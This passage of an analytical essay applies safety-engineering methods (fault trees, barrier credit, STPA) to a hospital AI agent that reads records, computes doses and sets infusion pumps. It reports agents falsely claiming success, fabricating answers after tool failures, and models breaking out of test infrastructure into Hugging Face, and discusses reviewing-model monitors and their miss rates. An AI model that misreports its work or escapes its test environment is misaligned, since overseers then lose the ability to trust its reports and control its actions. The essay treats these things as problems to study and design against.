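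A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admitted that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Anthropic now wants testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state the limits in the instructions and monitor the models in real time.

Isolation can get full credit if somebody verifies it before each use, but confidence in it should fall as models get better at finding unknown flaws. The hospital's agent is unlikely to attack its own network, so the more realistic danger is a misconfiguration, such as someone connecting a test version to a real pump by mistake. Once the agent is in service, isolation can't protect patients from F4, because that function exists to control a live pump.

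### How much credit the hospital's barriers earn

An engineer can rate the hospital's barriers against one failure at a time, as the process industry does. The pump again accepts rates of up to 20 millilitres an hour, and a 60-kilogram patient needs 6.

| Failure | Reviewing model | Pump's maximum | Pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| F4 requests 60 ml an hour because of a misplaced decimal point | A little credit, since it can redo the sum but may repeat the error | Full credit | None; doesn't see pump rates |
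| F4 requests 13.2 because F1 took pounds for kilograms | None; receives the same weight | None; the rate is allowed | None; doesn't see pump rates |
| F4 leaves an old rate running | None; there is no tool call to review | None; there is no request to reject | None; doesn't see pump rates |
| F3 writes an order with a tenfold overdose | A little credit, as above | None; F3 doesn't set the pump | Credit by day, at the measured miss rate; none at night |

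Even full credit for the pump covers only a narrow set of errors. If the decimal point moved the other way, the pump would accept 0.6 millilitres an hour, which could be just as dangerous for a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug. A child who weighs 15 kilograms needs 1.5 millilitres an hour, so a tenfold overdose would be 15, which is below the pump's maximum. On a children's ward, a pump with the same maximum would let many tenfold overdoses through.

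On the railway view, F4 stays critical however often the reviewing model catches other errors, and a fault tree shows why. The agent and the reviewer can both misread a weight that has no unit, so one cause is enough for an accident. The minimal cut set would contain two failures if the agent and the reviewer failed only for separate reasons.

The two tests now give similar lists. Under the harm-first view, all six of the agent's functions are critical. Under the railway view, with the barriers the hospital has today, F1 and F2 are critical because each can cause a wrong pump rate that nothing stops. F4 is also critical, as is F3 because of the night orders. F5, which alerts clinicians, is critical if the engineer treats the patient's collapse as a circumstance. Only F6, the discharge letter, might not be critical, if the hospital has planned and tested independent checks on it. F3 would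 stop being critical if the hospital held night orders for a pharmacist.

The tests' results would again differ more for an agent with better barriers. If every pump set its limits from a weight that a nurse had entered, and a separate system stopped infusions still running at the old rate when a doctor changed the dose, F4 might no longer count as safety-critical under the railway view, but it still would under the harm-first view.

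### Why an imperfect barrier can still be worth having

A vendor could object that the safety method gives the reviewing model too little weight, because the reviewer still stops about 79 of every 100 dangerous errors even with 20 per cent of failures in common.

The objection is right about the risk. Among Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with human approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic reviewer. The gap is large, though a model graded the sessions and the people who chose each mode may have differed in other ways. Mou and colleagues fed a reviewing model's warnings back to their agents, which cut the agents' harmful tool calls by 65 per cent on average.

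After the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise the test infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring with this incident in mind, so the monitoring might not work as well against a different one.

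None of this justifies a lower classification for F4. The reviewer misses 21 per cent of dangerous errors, so even if we ignore the data it shares with the agent, the tolerable failure rate for F4 is only about five times higher than it would be with no barrier. Moving from SIL 4 to SIL 2 on the railway scale requires a barrier that reduces dangerous failures by a factor of 100. The reviewer's fivefold reduction belongs in the estimate of the remaining risk, which helps the hospital decide whether to use the agent.

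The reviewer could also do harm if staff became less careful because of it, or if it raised so many false alarms that they learned to override it. The hospital can watch for both by recording every call the reviewer blocks and having a pharmacist judge whether the block was right. Those records would also provide a running count of F4's dangerous attempts, which the hospital otherwise lacks. The true number would be higher because the count leaves out errors the reviewer missed.

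## How to classify functions whose failures give no signal

Many barriers act only after a person or system notices a problem. A nurse answers an alarm, an operator stops a machine when a display shows a fault, and an agent tries again when a tool returns an error message. A silent failure produces no error, alarm or visibly odd output when it happens, so it doesn't trigger these barriers even when they are working properly.

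A hospital's own records can hide this weakness. Records showing that pharmacists caught 99 of the agent's 100 known errors leave out the errors nobody noticed. Planting wrong orders in the pharmacists' queue gives a more accurate catch rate, but only if some of the planted orders look reasonable.

### Three kinds of silent failure

An agent can produce a plausible wrong value, report that it has done something when it hasn't, or do nothing when it should act.

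| Kind | Example in the hospital | Barrier that fails to respond | Check that could reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong value | F1 takes a weight in pounds for kilograms | A pharmacist who looks for odd doses | Compare the weight with one from the bed scales |
| False report of success | The agent tells a doctor that it has cancelled an order, but the order is still active | The doctor, who would otherwise have cancelled it by hand | Have a separate program look up the order |
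| Missing action | F5 sends no alert when a patient's blood pressure collapses | A nurse who relies on the alert | Give F5 a dangerous test reading and see whether an alert arrives |

Reviewers can inspect a plausible wrong value, but when an action is missing, the reviewing model has no tool call to review and the pharmacist has no order to check. A false report can be worse than no report because it discourages people from checking. A doctor who hears nothing about a cancellation may check the order, but one who reads that the agent cancelled it probably won't.

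A failure can also give no signal to one barrier and a clear signal to another. A pump rate of 13.2 millilitres an hour is within the pump's limits, but a nurse who knows that the patient should get 6 would spot it at once. So for each failure, the engineer has to ask what information would reach each barrier.

### Whether a barrier can act in time

The comparison used to judge whether a failure is reversible in practice also applies to barriers. A barrier that depends on detection counts only if the time to detect the failure (D) plus the time to act (A) is shorter than the time to harm (H). D may be a few seconds if the failure sets off an alarm, but for a silent failure it lasts until the next check that would reveal the failure. If no check would reveal it, D has no upper limit and the barrier does not count.

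Suppose nurses give a drug 45 minutes after the agent writes the order. A pharmacist who has to release each order will always see it before the patient gets the drug, but one who reviews all the orders at the end of a shift usually won't. The later review may still keep the same fault from reaching more patients.

The time it takes to detect a failure can greatly affect risk. Jovicic includes the Swiss rail safety authority's model of a level crossing on a quiet road, with at most ten trains and 1.5 road vehicles an hour. The situation is dangerous when the warning to road users has failed unnoticed and someone is on or approaching the crossing. The authority assumes that a failure stays undiscovered for up to eight hours. Cutting that time to one hour reduces the modelled accident rate to about a sixth, although the equipment is no more reliable. If the time rose to a day or more, the risk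 would be unacceptable unless the crossing failed less often than the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The authority allows eight hours partly because so few people pass by to report a fault. The limit is one hour at a busier type of crossing, where a light or signal also alerts train drivers to faults. Less traffic puts fewer people at risk but lets a failure last longer. F5 is similar on a ward of stable patients, because it rarely has to send an alert and nobody is surprised when none arrives.

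These results come from a model, not from accident records. The example also makes the company that runs the track responsible for guaranteeing the maximum time. A hospital could likewise name someone responsible for how long a failure of F5 can go unnoticed.

### A weight in pounds read as kilograms

Suppose a patient weighs 154 pounds (70 kilograms), but the hospital record lists the weight as 154 without a unit, and F1 treats the number as kilograms. For a drug dosed at 2 milligrams per kilogram, F2 then gives 308 milligrams instead of 140.

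A pharmacist who sees only the order has little reason to question a dose of 308 milligrams, because it is right for someone who weighs 154 kilograms, and hospitals do treat such patients. If tests showed that the pharmacist misses one wrong order in 100, they probably used orders that looked odd, such as ones with a misplaced decimal point. The miss rate for this error could be close to 100 per cent.

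A fixed ceiling on the dose has the same weakness as the pump's maximum rate. A ceiling of 400 milligrams, which is enough for a 200-kilogram patient, blocks this error only when the patient actually weighs more than about 91 kilograms.

The pharmacist's check, like the reviewing model, needs a weight that doesn't pass through F1. If a nurse entered the patient's weight from the bed scales, the medication system could recompute the dose and hold any order that differed from it by more than 10 per cent. It would hold the order for 308 milligrams before the patient got any of the drug, which would also meet the timing condition. F1 remains critical until the hospital has a check like this.

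### Alerts that stop without warning

F5 can stop working at noon without anyone noticing until a patient collapses. Staff can test it at fixed intervals, and a short formula shows how much this helps. If failures occur at a rate λ and the tests are τ hours apart, a failure is equally likely at any moment between two tests, so it lasts τ/2 hours on average before a test reveals it. The share of time for which F5 is out of action, known as its unavailability, is therefore

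average unavailability ≈ λτ/2

With one undetected failure per 1,000 hours and weekly tests, the formula gives 0.001 × 168 ÷ 2 = 0.084, or 8.4 per cent. It slightly overstates the result for long test intervals (the exact figure for weekly tests is 7.9 per cent) and leaves out repair time.

| Time between tests | Share of time F5 is out of action | Alerts missed if 50 patients a year collapse |
|---|---|---|
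| One week | 8.4% | About 4 a year |
| One day | 1.2% | About 1 every 20 months |
| Eight hours | 0.4% | About 1 every 5 years |
| One hour | 0.05% | About 1 every 40 years |

These tests make it less likely that F5 is out of action when a patient collapses, but they can't help a patient who collapses while it is, because harm may come within minutes. F5 reduces the number of collapses that nobody hears about by a factor of about 12 with weekly tests and 250 with tests every eight hours. A factor of 250 is in the range for SIL 2, but 12 is well below it. Both figures are based on the assumption that F5 fails independently of the patients' condition. They are too high if F5 tends to fail when several patients get worse at once and the agent has more to read.

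The tests must also exercise the whole function. A test message shows that messages get through but not that the agent reads blood pressures correctly. If the eight-hourly tests miss one failure in ten and staff run a complete test only once a year, the missed failures would disable F5 about a third of the time.

A complete test would add a fictitious patient with falling blood pressure and confirm that an alert reaches a nurse's phone. The hospital could also have F5 send a signal every minute to a separate device that sounds an alarm when the signals stop. This would reveal a total stoppage, but an agent can send its signals on time and still misread every blood pressure, so the hospital would still need the fictitious patient.

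### How often agents fail silently

Several recent studies measure how often this happens, though some measure something slightly different. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reexamined a widely used test of tool calling that checks only the final state of a simulated service, so a model can delete a file, create it again and still pass. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed the models' calls and counted the unrequested ones that deleted data, reached other people, moved money or had physical effects. The top-scoring model among 11 openly available ones lost 14.5 points when these calls counted against it.

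The study shows what a check of the final state can miss, though it doesn't measure false claims of success. If F4 ran a pump at the wrong rate for 25 minutes and then corrected it, a check at the end of the shift would find the right rate, although the patient had already received the extra drug. A hospital should therefore check the pump's log of changes as well as its current setting.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false reports by comparing what customer-service agents told customers with what the simulated company's database contained. It covers 9,876 conversations by models from eight families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and claimed success in 616 of those failures. On airline and retail tasks, they made such a false claim in about one conversation in ten. On a set of tasks in everyday apps, agents claimed success in 75.8 per cent of failures,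 but that figure covers older models and leaves out agents that always claimed success or never reported a result.

Advani also asked five language models to find the false claims by reading the conversations. When the best model flagged the tenth of conversations it rated most suspicious, it found 13 per cent of the false claims, while a random tenth would contain about 10 per cent. The models tended to rate confident closing messages as true. A simple statistical classifier found 72 per cent, but half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or vice versa. More recent models may do better, but a hospital can check whether the agent has cancelled an order by looking up the order.

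Plausible wrong values are harder to notice than error messages. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks with tools that were deliberately made to fail. In some runs a tool returned an explicit error, and in others it returned a value of the right type but with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of runs with an explicit error and 58.8 per cent of runs with a wrong value.

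The 58.8 per cent figure overstates how well the models detected failures, because they also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of runs in which the call had succeeded. If they would have raised false alarms at the same rate in the other runs, the wrong value itself prompted a reaction only about 44 per cent of the time. Models that reason at length before answering noticed fewer problems than their ordinary counterparts. Telling models to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair that received this instruction.

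*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested a different instruction, which worked well. The study put 688 questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. The model could answer them only with a tool, and the tool was set to return nothing usable. The model never made up an answer or a false excuse when the tool reported an error, but it did one or the other 45.3 per cent of the time when the tool reported success with the value blacked out. Across all the questions the rate was 14.1 per cent, and it fell to 0.87 per cent when the model was instructed to write first whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed.

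The two instructions probably had different results because the models could see that a blacked-out value was useless. A model that has to say whether it got an answer can then tell that it didn't. A wrong number in the right format gives no such clue, so the second instruction might help F1 when a weight is missing, but it wouldn't help with 154.

Software that an agent calls can also hide a failure. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent deliberately flawed requests to live commercial services. A search for people with the job title "vice_president" returned no results and no error, because the service listed the title only as "vp", which had 28,417 results. When 12 models used such services in ordinary tasks, they detected the problem in 12 per cent of cases and never repaired it. In 41 per cent of cases, they told the user that nothing existed. Similarly, F1 could search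 the hospital record for an allergy under a term that the record doesn't use, find nothing and report that the patient has no allergies.

A fairly easy remedy is to describe a service's rules in a form that software can check. All 111 flawed requests produced an error when the rules were described this way, but 44 of 61 requests failed silently when the rules appeared only in explanatory text. All four researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company that supplied access to the services, but they have published the records of individual calls. The hospital could apply the same idea by making the record system reject any weight without a unit. A nurse could still enter 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, and only a second weight would reveal that mistake.

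Missing actions have received the least study. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested embodied agents, which move around and handle objects, and counted how often they completed a task without reporting it. One model reached the goal in 399 runs but never reported it in 201 of them. After reaching the goal, it mostly issued commands to move. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake in only four runs. The result is a weak guide to F5, which has to recognise an emergency rather than the end of its own task, but it suggests that omission rates vary widely between models. A hospital that changes the model behind F5 should measure F5's failure rate again.

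### No credit without a signal

An engineer who credits barriers can account for silent failures by giving a barrier no credit against a failure that doesn't produce the signal the barrier needs. For each way a function could fail dangerously, the engineer writes down what each barrier would have to receive in order to act, and removes the barriers that wouldn't receive it. If no barrier is left for one of these failures, that failure is a minimal cut set by itself and the function is critical.

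This changes the result for F3, which seemed to become safety-related if night orders were held for a pharmacist. F3 can also write an ordinary order for the wrong patient, and a pharmacist who sees only the order can't tell. F3 therefore stays critical, even if a pharmacist checks every order, unless the pharmacist can also see the doctor's instruction and the patient's diagnosis from a source that the agent can't alter.

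A few silent failures remove most of a barrier's credit. If one dangerous order in ten looks normal to the pharmacist, a hundredfold credit falls to about ninefold, the same drop as when one failure in ten disables the barrier. Giving the pharmacist better information would restore much of that credit.

On the military's scale, failing without a signal can put a function in the most autonomous category, because that category is for software with no possibility of planned detection and intervention. Under the harm-first view, the lack of a signal doesn't change the classification, which ignores barriers, but it raises the estimate of the remaining risk. Syed and colleagues include detectability in their severity ratings, but they give the lower of their two grades to an agent that marks a task complete without solving it. That seems too lenient for a function like F3, because a false report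 can lead the one person who would have caught the failure to stop checking.

### Whether every output becomes critical

Almost anything a language model writes could be wrong without looking wrong. The rule still doesn't make harmless functions, such as booking meeting rooms, safety-critical, because they need no barrier. The more serious concern is that it could make all six of the hospital agent's functions safety-critical.

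Some checks work without a signal from the function. A separate program can compare the resulting state, such as the order in the medication system or the rate on the pump, with what it should be. Such a check runs whether or not anyone suspects a failure, and analysts can credit it like any other independent barrier.

There is some evidence that these checks work. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models design machine parts by writing code, and software measured every part exactly. The models made 156 attempts across 13 tasks under each set of conditions. When they worked in one go, 14.1 per cent of attempts produced a part that looked valid and that the model claimed was finished, but that didn't meet the specification. This fell to 3.2 per cent when the models had to see the measurements of their final part before they could claim to have finished.

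Most of the improvement seems to have come from that requirement. When the models had the same measurements but didn't have to look at them before finishing, 14 attempts failed silently, compared with five when they had to look. Advani's customer-service tests also fit the reply. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could see the state of the phone, the agents falsely claimed success in only 3 per cent of their failures. But this was the only such set of tasks, and it may have differed from the others in other ways.

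A reduction from 14.1 to 3.2 per cent is about fourfold, which would earn little credit on the railway scale. The measurements were independent of the models, but the model that designed the part also decided whether the measurements matched the specification. An ordinary program could make that comparison more reliably wherever the requirement is exact, as it is for a dose.

The check can also miss failures. Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their measuring software partway through the study and found that 18 parts that had passed were wrong. These parts accounted for 17 of the 48 silent failures in the regraded results, so the original check had missed more than a third of them. A hospital should test a state check with planted failures before relying on it, as it would test a pharmacist.

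A suitable check for F4 would be a program that compares each pump's actual rate with the doctor's current order once a minute. It would detect a rate of 13.2 instead of 6 within a minute. If a nurse then takes five minutes to correct the rate, D + A is six minutes, well under the 25 minutes before the error becomes dangerous, so the check counts. The program would also catch an old rate that keeps running after a doctor has cut the dose, which neither the pump's maximum nor the reviewing model can do. But it must not take the correct rate from an order that F3 wrote using the wrong weight, because the pump would then match the order and the program would miss the error.

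Some outputs have no separate record that a program can simply compare them with. A program can check the list of medicines in a discharge letter against the drug chart, but it can't easily check whether the agent's account of the patient's illness leaves out something important. Someone has to read the notes and judge, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. If an omission could seriously harm the patient, the hospital has to treat writing that account as a critical function or let a doctor write that part of the letter.

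## Whether to classify single functions or whole chains of tool calls

All the tests so far start with a list of functions and label each one. Some safety engineers object to starting with a list, because patients can be harmed even when every function works as its designers specified.

Suppose the hospital's pharmacy runs short of a drug, and its stock-control agent sends the wards double-strength bags. The hospital agent's function F4 keeps setting pumps to 6 millilitres an hour, which was right for the old bags, so patients receive twice the dose. The stock agent followed its rules, and F4 set the rate its specification required. One could still say that F4 failed, since it did the wrong thing, but testing F4 against its specification would not have revealed this fault.

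### Accidents in which every part worked

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several real cases of this kind. In one, the Mars Polar Lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs registered the landing. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

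A less serious case involved car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the devices, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson and Thomas conclude that engineers should study how parts interact before they judge the parts. Their method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a matter of control. On this view, an accident happens when a person or device fails to keep a system within its limits.

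| Step | What the engineer does | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Lists the outcomes that the people affected will not accept | A patient dies or is injured |
| Hazards | Lists the system states that lead to a loss in the worst conditions | A patient receives a drug faster than is safe |
| Control structure | Draws who commands whom and what information comes back | The doctor instructs the agent, the agent sets the pump, and the pump reports its rate |
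| Unsafe control actions | Finds the circumstances in which each command would create a hazard | The agent keeps the usual rate although the bag is double strength |
| Constraints | Turns the hazards and unsafe actions into rules for the system | The pump must not run until it has confirmed the strength of the bag |

A command can be unsafe in four ways, and F4 has an example of each. The agent may fail to lower a pump's rate after a doctor has cut the dose. It may set a rate that is wrong for the patient. It may give a correct command too early, by raising the rate for a weaker bag before the nurse has taken down the stronger one. Or it may leave a fast starting dose running for too long.

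The engineer then asks why each unsafe command might occur. One possible cause is that whoever or whatever gives the command has a wrong belief about the thing it controls. With the double-strength bags, the agent assumes the usual strength and gets no information that would correct it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) objects that breaking a system into functions doesn't help engineers find functions that are missing or unsafe as designed. None of the hospital agent's six functions reads the strength of a bag, so an engineer would have no such function to label.

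STPA also resembles the harm-first view in that engineers keep an unsafe command on the list even if a safeguard would probably stop it, and they judge the safeguard later.

The handbook reports that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. That is a strong claim from people who teach the method. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also favours STPA, but acknowledges that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list.

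### Three attempts to apply STPA to AI

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the hospital's problem. It argues that the risk from agents lies less in single tool calls than in how tools, data and context combine. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change an event and send email. A user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. Each of the three tools works properly, but the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why.

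They start from what the people affected value, such as privacy and prompt notice, and turn each value into a loss. From the losses they derive requirements, and from the requirements they derive rules that software can check before each tool call. There are four kinds of rule:

- A blocklist forbids certain flows, such as private data going into an email.
- A mustlist requires certain flows, such as one email to each participant after a change.
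- An allowlist lets safe flows go ahead without asking anyone.
- The remaining cases need the user's confirmation.

Software outside the agent has to enforce these rules. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for sequences that break a rule. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place, and the agent could still move an event and notify people. Alloy searches only sequences up to a set length, and the model contained no real language model or email system. The result supports the logic of the rules, but it doesn't show that a working agent would remain useful under them or that anyone would label the data correctly.

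Barrett and colleagues offer a checklist of AI features that could make each part of a control loop fail (the controller, the means of sending commands, the controlled process and the sensors). For example, an AI system may work so much faster than the person supervising it that a correct command to stop arrives too late. They tried the checklist on an imaginary intelligence agency whose agent reads chats and flags possible bomb threats, and found it straightforward to use. This is modest evidence, since they applied their own checklist to a case they had invented. They also left out systems with several agents, so the checklist doesn't cover the stock agent and the hospital agent.

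*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a typical AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. It combines STPA with two related methods. The first checks whether a planned system of controls is complete, and it showed that AI companies' published safety frameworks name someone who can expand an AI model's use but no counterpart who can restrict it. The second looks for ways ordinary variation could cause harm without any failure. For instance, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with its code may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code.

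A company that tests only the model would miss problems like these. But Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they don't know whether the problems occur in practice, and they accept that other analysts might have listed different ones. They did not rank the problems because they had no data on how often things go wrong. A hospital that used STPA would still have to decide which functions need the strictest assurance.

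### Tracing a harmful result back through the functions

Defenders of function labels can accept much of this criticism and keep the labels if they also map how the functions connect. An engineer draws a point for each function and an arrow wherever one function uses another's output. The engineer then follows the arrows backwards from each kind of harm to find every path that can lead to it, and marks where an independent barrier blocks a path.

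A function then inherits the label of whatever uses its output, unless a barrier lies between them. If h(f) is the label that function f earns from harm it causes directly, its final label is

c(f) = the strictest of h(f), c(g₁), c(g₂), …

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the functions that use f's output with no adequate barrier in between. Tran and colleagues follow a similar rule for functions that several others share. Doshi and colleagues apply the idea to privacy: information derived from private information must be at least as private.

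Five arrows connect the hospital agent's functions. F1 supplies patient data to F2, F5 and F6, and F2 supplies a dose to F3 and F4. Both F1 and F2 look harmless when judged alone, because F1 only reads data and F2 only does arithmetic, so neither changes anything outside the agent.

Suppose the hospital has made orders much safer by requiring a pharmacist to release each one. The pharmacist sees the doctor's instruction, the diagnosis and a weight that a nurse entered from the bed scales. Pump rates still go straight to the pumps.

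| Error | Path to the patient | Barrier that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| F1 takes pounds for kilograms | F1, F2, F3, order | Pharmacist, who has a second weight |
| F1 takes pounds for kilograms | F1, F2, F4, pump | None |
| F2 gives a tenth of the right dose | F2, F3, order | Pharmacist |
| F2 gives a tenth of the right dose | F2, F4, pump | None; the pump rejects only high rates |
| F3 enters an order for the wrong patient | F3, order | Pharmacist, who has the doctor's instruction |

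F3 is now only safety-related, but F1 and F2 remain critical because of the path through the pump. The function that reads a weight therefore needs stricter assurance than the one that writes medication orders, which few people would guess from a list of what each function does.

The engineer has to trace errors along the paths, not just labels. Without the second weight, the pharmacist might still catch most of the mistakes that F3 itself makes, such as a miscopied digit. If the engineer gave F3 a lighter label for that reason and let F1 inherit it, that label would be wrong for F1, because the pharmacist could not tell that a dose was based on the wrong weight.

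The drawing also helps the hospital decide where to put a new barrier. If the record system compared each weight with the bed scales before F1 could use it, one check would protect both the orders and the pumps. The check would not catch errors F2 makes afterwards, so F2 would stay critical.

Some paths are loops. F3 writes orders into the medication system, and F1 may read them the next day as part of the patient's history. A wrong dose can then look like the patient's usual dose, and a check that compares today's order with yesterday's would approve the same wrong dose again. Carlucci and colleagues describe a similar loop in which a coding agent's work gradually becomes the standard for judging its later work.

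This method only partly answers the objection about interactions, because an engineer can draw only the arrows that somebody has thought of. Nobody would have drawn one from the pharmacy's stock agent to the pump. STPA gives the engineer a better chance of finding that arrow, since it requires asking what each controller needs to know. The two methods work well together because STPA traces every unsafe command to a loss, and its users can rank the losses. An engineer could therefore use STPA to find the missing arrows and then assign labels.

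### How errors add up

A long chain can be unreliable even if each step is fairly good. If each of ten steps has a 1 per cent chance of an undetected error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, or 9.6 per cent

Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one undetected error is 39 per cent. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent over ten steps would require an undetected error rate of no more than about 1 in 1,000 per step.

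Errors in an agent are unlikely to be independent, but that matters less here than it does for barriers. The share of runs containing any error would be 1 per cent if the ten errors always happened together and 10 per cent if they never did, so the independent figure is close to the worst case. Shared causes concentrate errors in fewer runs, whereas they make barriers more likely to all fail at once.

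Many of those errors do no harm. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9 per cent of runs that ended successfully. The 9.6 per cent is therefore an upper estimate of how often a chain ends badly, and an engineer needs to know which errors would reach the patient.

An engineer can also overcount a barrier that serves several steps. Suppose the reviewing model misses one error in ten, and a wrong weight passes through three tool calls: F1 reads it, F3 writes an order based on it, and F4 sets a pump to match. An engineer who credited the reviewer at each call would calculate 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 and expect the error to get through once in 1,000 cases. But if the reviewer misses the wrong weight at the first call, it will probably miss it at the next two, because they add no new evidence of the error. The true figure is close to one in ten, so the engineer should count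 the reviewer once. If F2 misplaces a decimal point and F3 later picks the wrong patient, the reviewer has a separate chance to catch each error.

A shared barrier can also leave many paths open at once when it fails. If the reviewing model is offline for an hour, nothing reviews the calls made in that hour. The engineer should therefore enter the reviewer in the fault tree as one item that appears in many places, rather than as a separate item for each function.

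The same people may set the rules for barriers that look separate. In the coding company that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, one set of policies governed the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues expect people to relax all four over time for the same reasons, such as pressure to work faster and weariness with false alarms. In the hospital, one committee might set the pumps' maximum rates, the pharmacists' checklist and the reviewing model's instructions, so a single decision to allow higher doses would weaken all three.

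### Where errors start in real runs

Recent studies of agents suggest that errors often start early and carry through to much later steps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes an agent that had to find charging stations near the oldest hospital in an area. Its search for the hospital returned nothing, so the agent made up an answer and then searched for charging stations near the wrong hospital. The second search worked, and the final answer followed logically from its results.

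*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures, drawn from 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In the 88 runs from the larger of its two collections, the error typically entered 18 per cent of the way through, and another two-thirds of the run passed before its result was visible. Across all 95 runs, the wrong information typically passed through five steps in between.

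In 68 of the runs, or 72 per cent, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence available but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the wrong information. Often the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

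These results support the case for tracing paths. If the hospital put all its effort into F4 because F4 touches the pump, it would be working at the end of a chain where the error usually starts near the beginning. Misread information, which would include a misread weight, also seemed to travel further than invented information, with a median of 8.5 steps compared with five, although only ten runs involved a misreading.

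A language model, Claude, annotated the runs in the study, and nobody has yet checked how far human annotators would agree. In 59 per cent of the 88 runs with human labels, Claude's starting point fell within one step of the one people had marked as decisive. Nearly all the runs were attempts to answer questions or write programs in closed test environments, and 92 of the 95 changed nothing in a shared system. Because Wang and colleagues chose only failed runs, their figures can't show how often an early error leads to failure.

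They also found a failure that no list of agent functions would include. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. An engineer who classified only F1 to F6 would miss the hospital equivalent, in which ordinary software sends a default pump rate after the agent crashes.

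Early errors are also hard to find afterwards. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested how accurately investigators' tools can locate the step that caused a failure. For one multi-agent system, the tools found the right step 52 per cent of the time when it came late in the run and 8 per cent when it came early. A hospital that classified functions from its incident reports would probably be too strict with F4 and too lenient with F1.

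### When labels on tools and functions stop being true

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing and calling tools. A tool's maker can label it, for example as read-only or as able to destroy data. Doshi and colleagues point out that these labels are optional and minimal, and that the standard's guidance is to treat tools as untrusted.

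Even accurate labels of this kind would miss dangerous combinations, because they describe what a tool can do by itself, while the harm depends on where its output goes next. In the calendar example, one tool only reads and another sends ordinary email, but together they reveal a medical secret. F1 is critical even though it is read-only. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, counts the use of a harmless tool in the wrong context as a separate type of failure.

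Doshi and colleagues would require labels for a tool's capabilities, how confidential its data is and whether its output has been verified. The hospital's record system could use the last label to mark a weight from the bed scales as verified and any other weight as unverified, and a rule could then stop F4 from using unverified weights. Someone would still have to make sure that the labels were right, which Doshi and colleagues expect to be harder in an open market of tools than inside one company.

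Labels on functions can also become wrong when something else changes. Suppose the hospital has classified F6, which drafts discharge letters, as only safety-related because a doctor and a pharmacist check each letter's list of medicines. The hospital then gives the agent a tool that reads old discharge letters when a patient returns. A wrong weight in an old letter can now reach the pump through F1, F2 and F4, so F6's label is out of date even though F6 itself hasn't changed.

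A new permission can do the same by removing a barrier. If the agent gains the right to edit weights in the record, it can overwrite the figure from the bed scales, and the pharmacist's second weight is no longer independent. A newly connected agent adds a set of paths, as the pharmacy's stock agent did. Replacing the agent's model adds no new path, but Carlucci and colleagues warn that controls tuned to the old model may be unsuited to the new one from the first day.

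Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal review of changes, since controls tend to decay while nothing goes wrong. To keep that review fairly small, the hospital's engineer can add the new arrows to the drawing after each change and reclassify only the functions whose output can now reach something new, along with any barrier whose information the change could affect. The system that runs the agent's tool calls should refuse any tool that isn't in the drawing, so nobody can skip the review.

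### What each approach costs

Listing every chain is impossible for an agent that can use its functions in any order. Six functions allow about 60 million different sequences of ten steps, and a seventh raises that to about 282 million. Most of those sequences are pointless, but someone would have to review them to identify which ones.

Tracing arrows avoids most of this work. Six functions can have at most 30 arrows between them, and seven can have 42. An engineer can examine 30 in a day or two. But a drawing of arrows doesn't record order or timing, so it can't show that a correct rate change becomes dangerous if it comes before the nurse has changed the bag.

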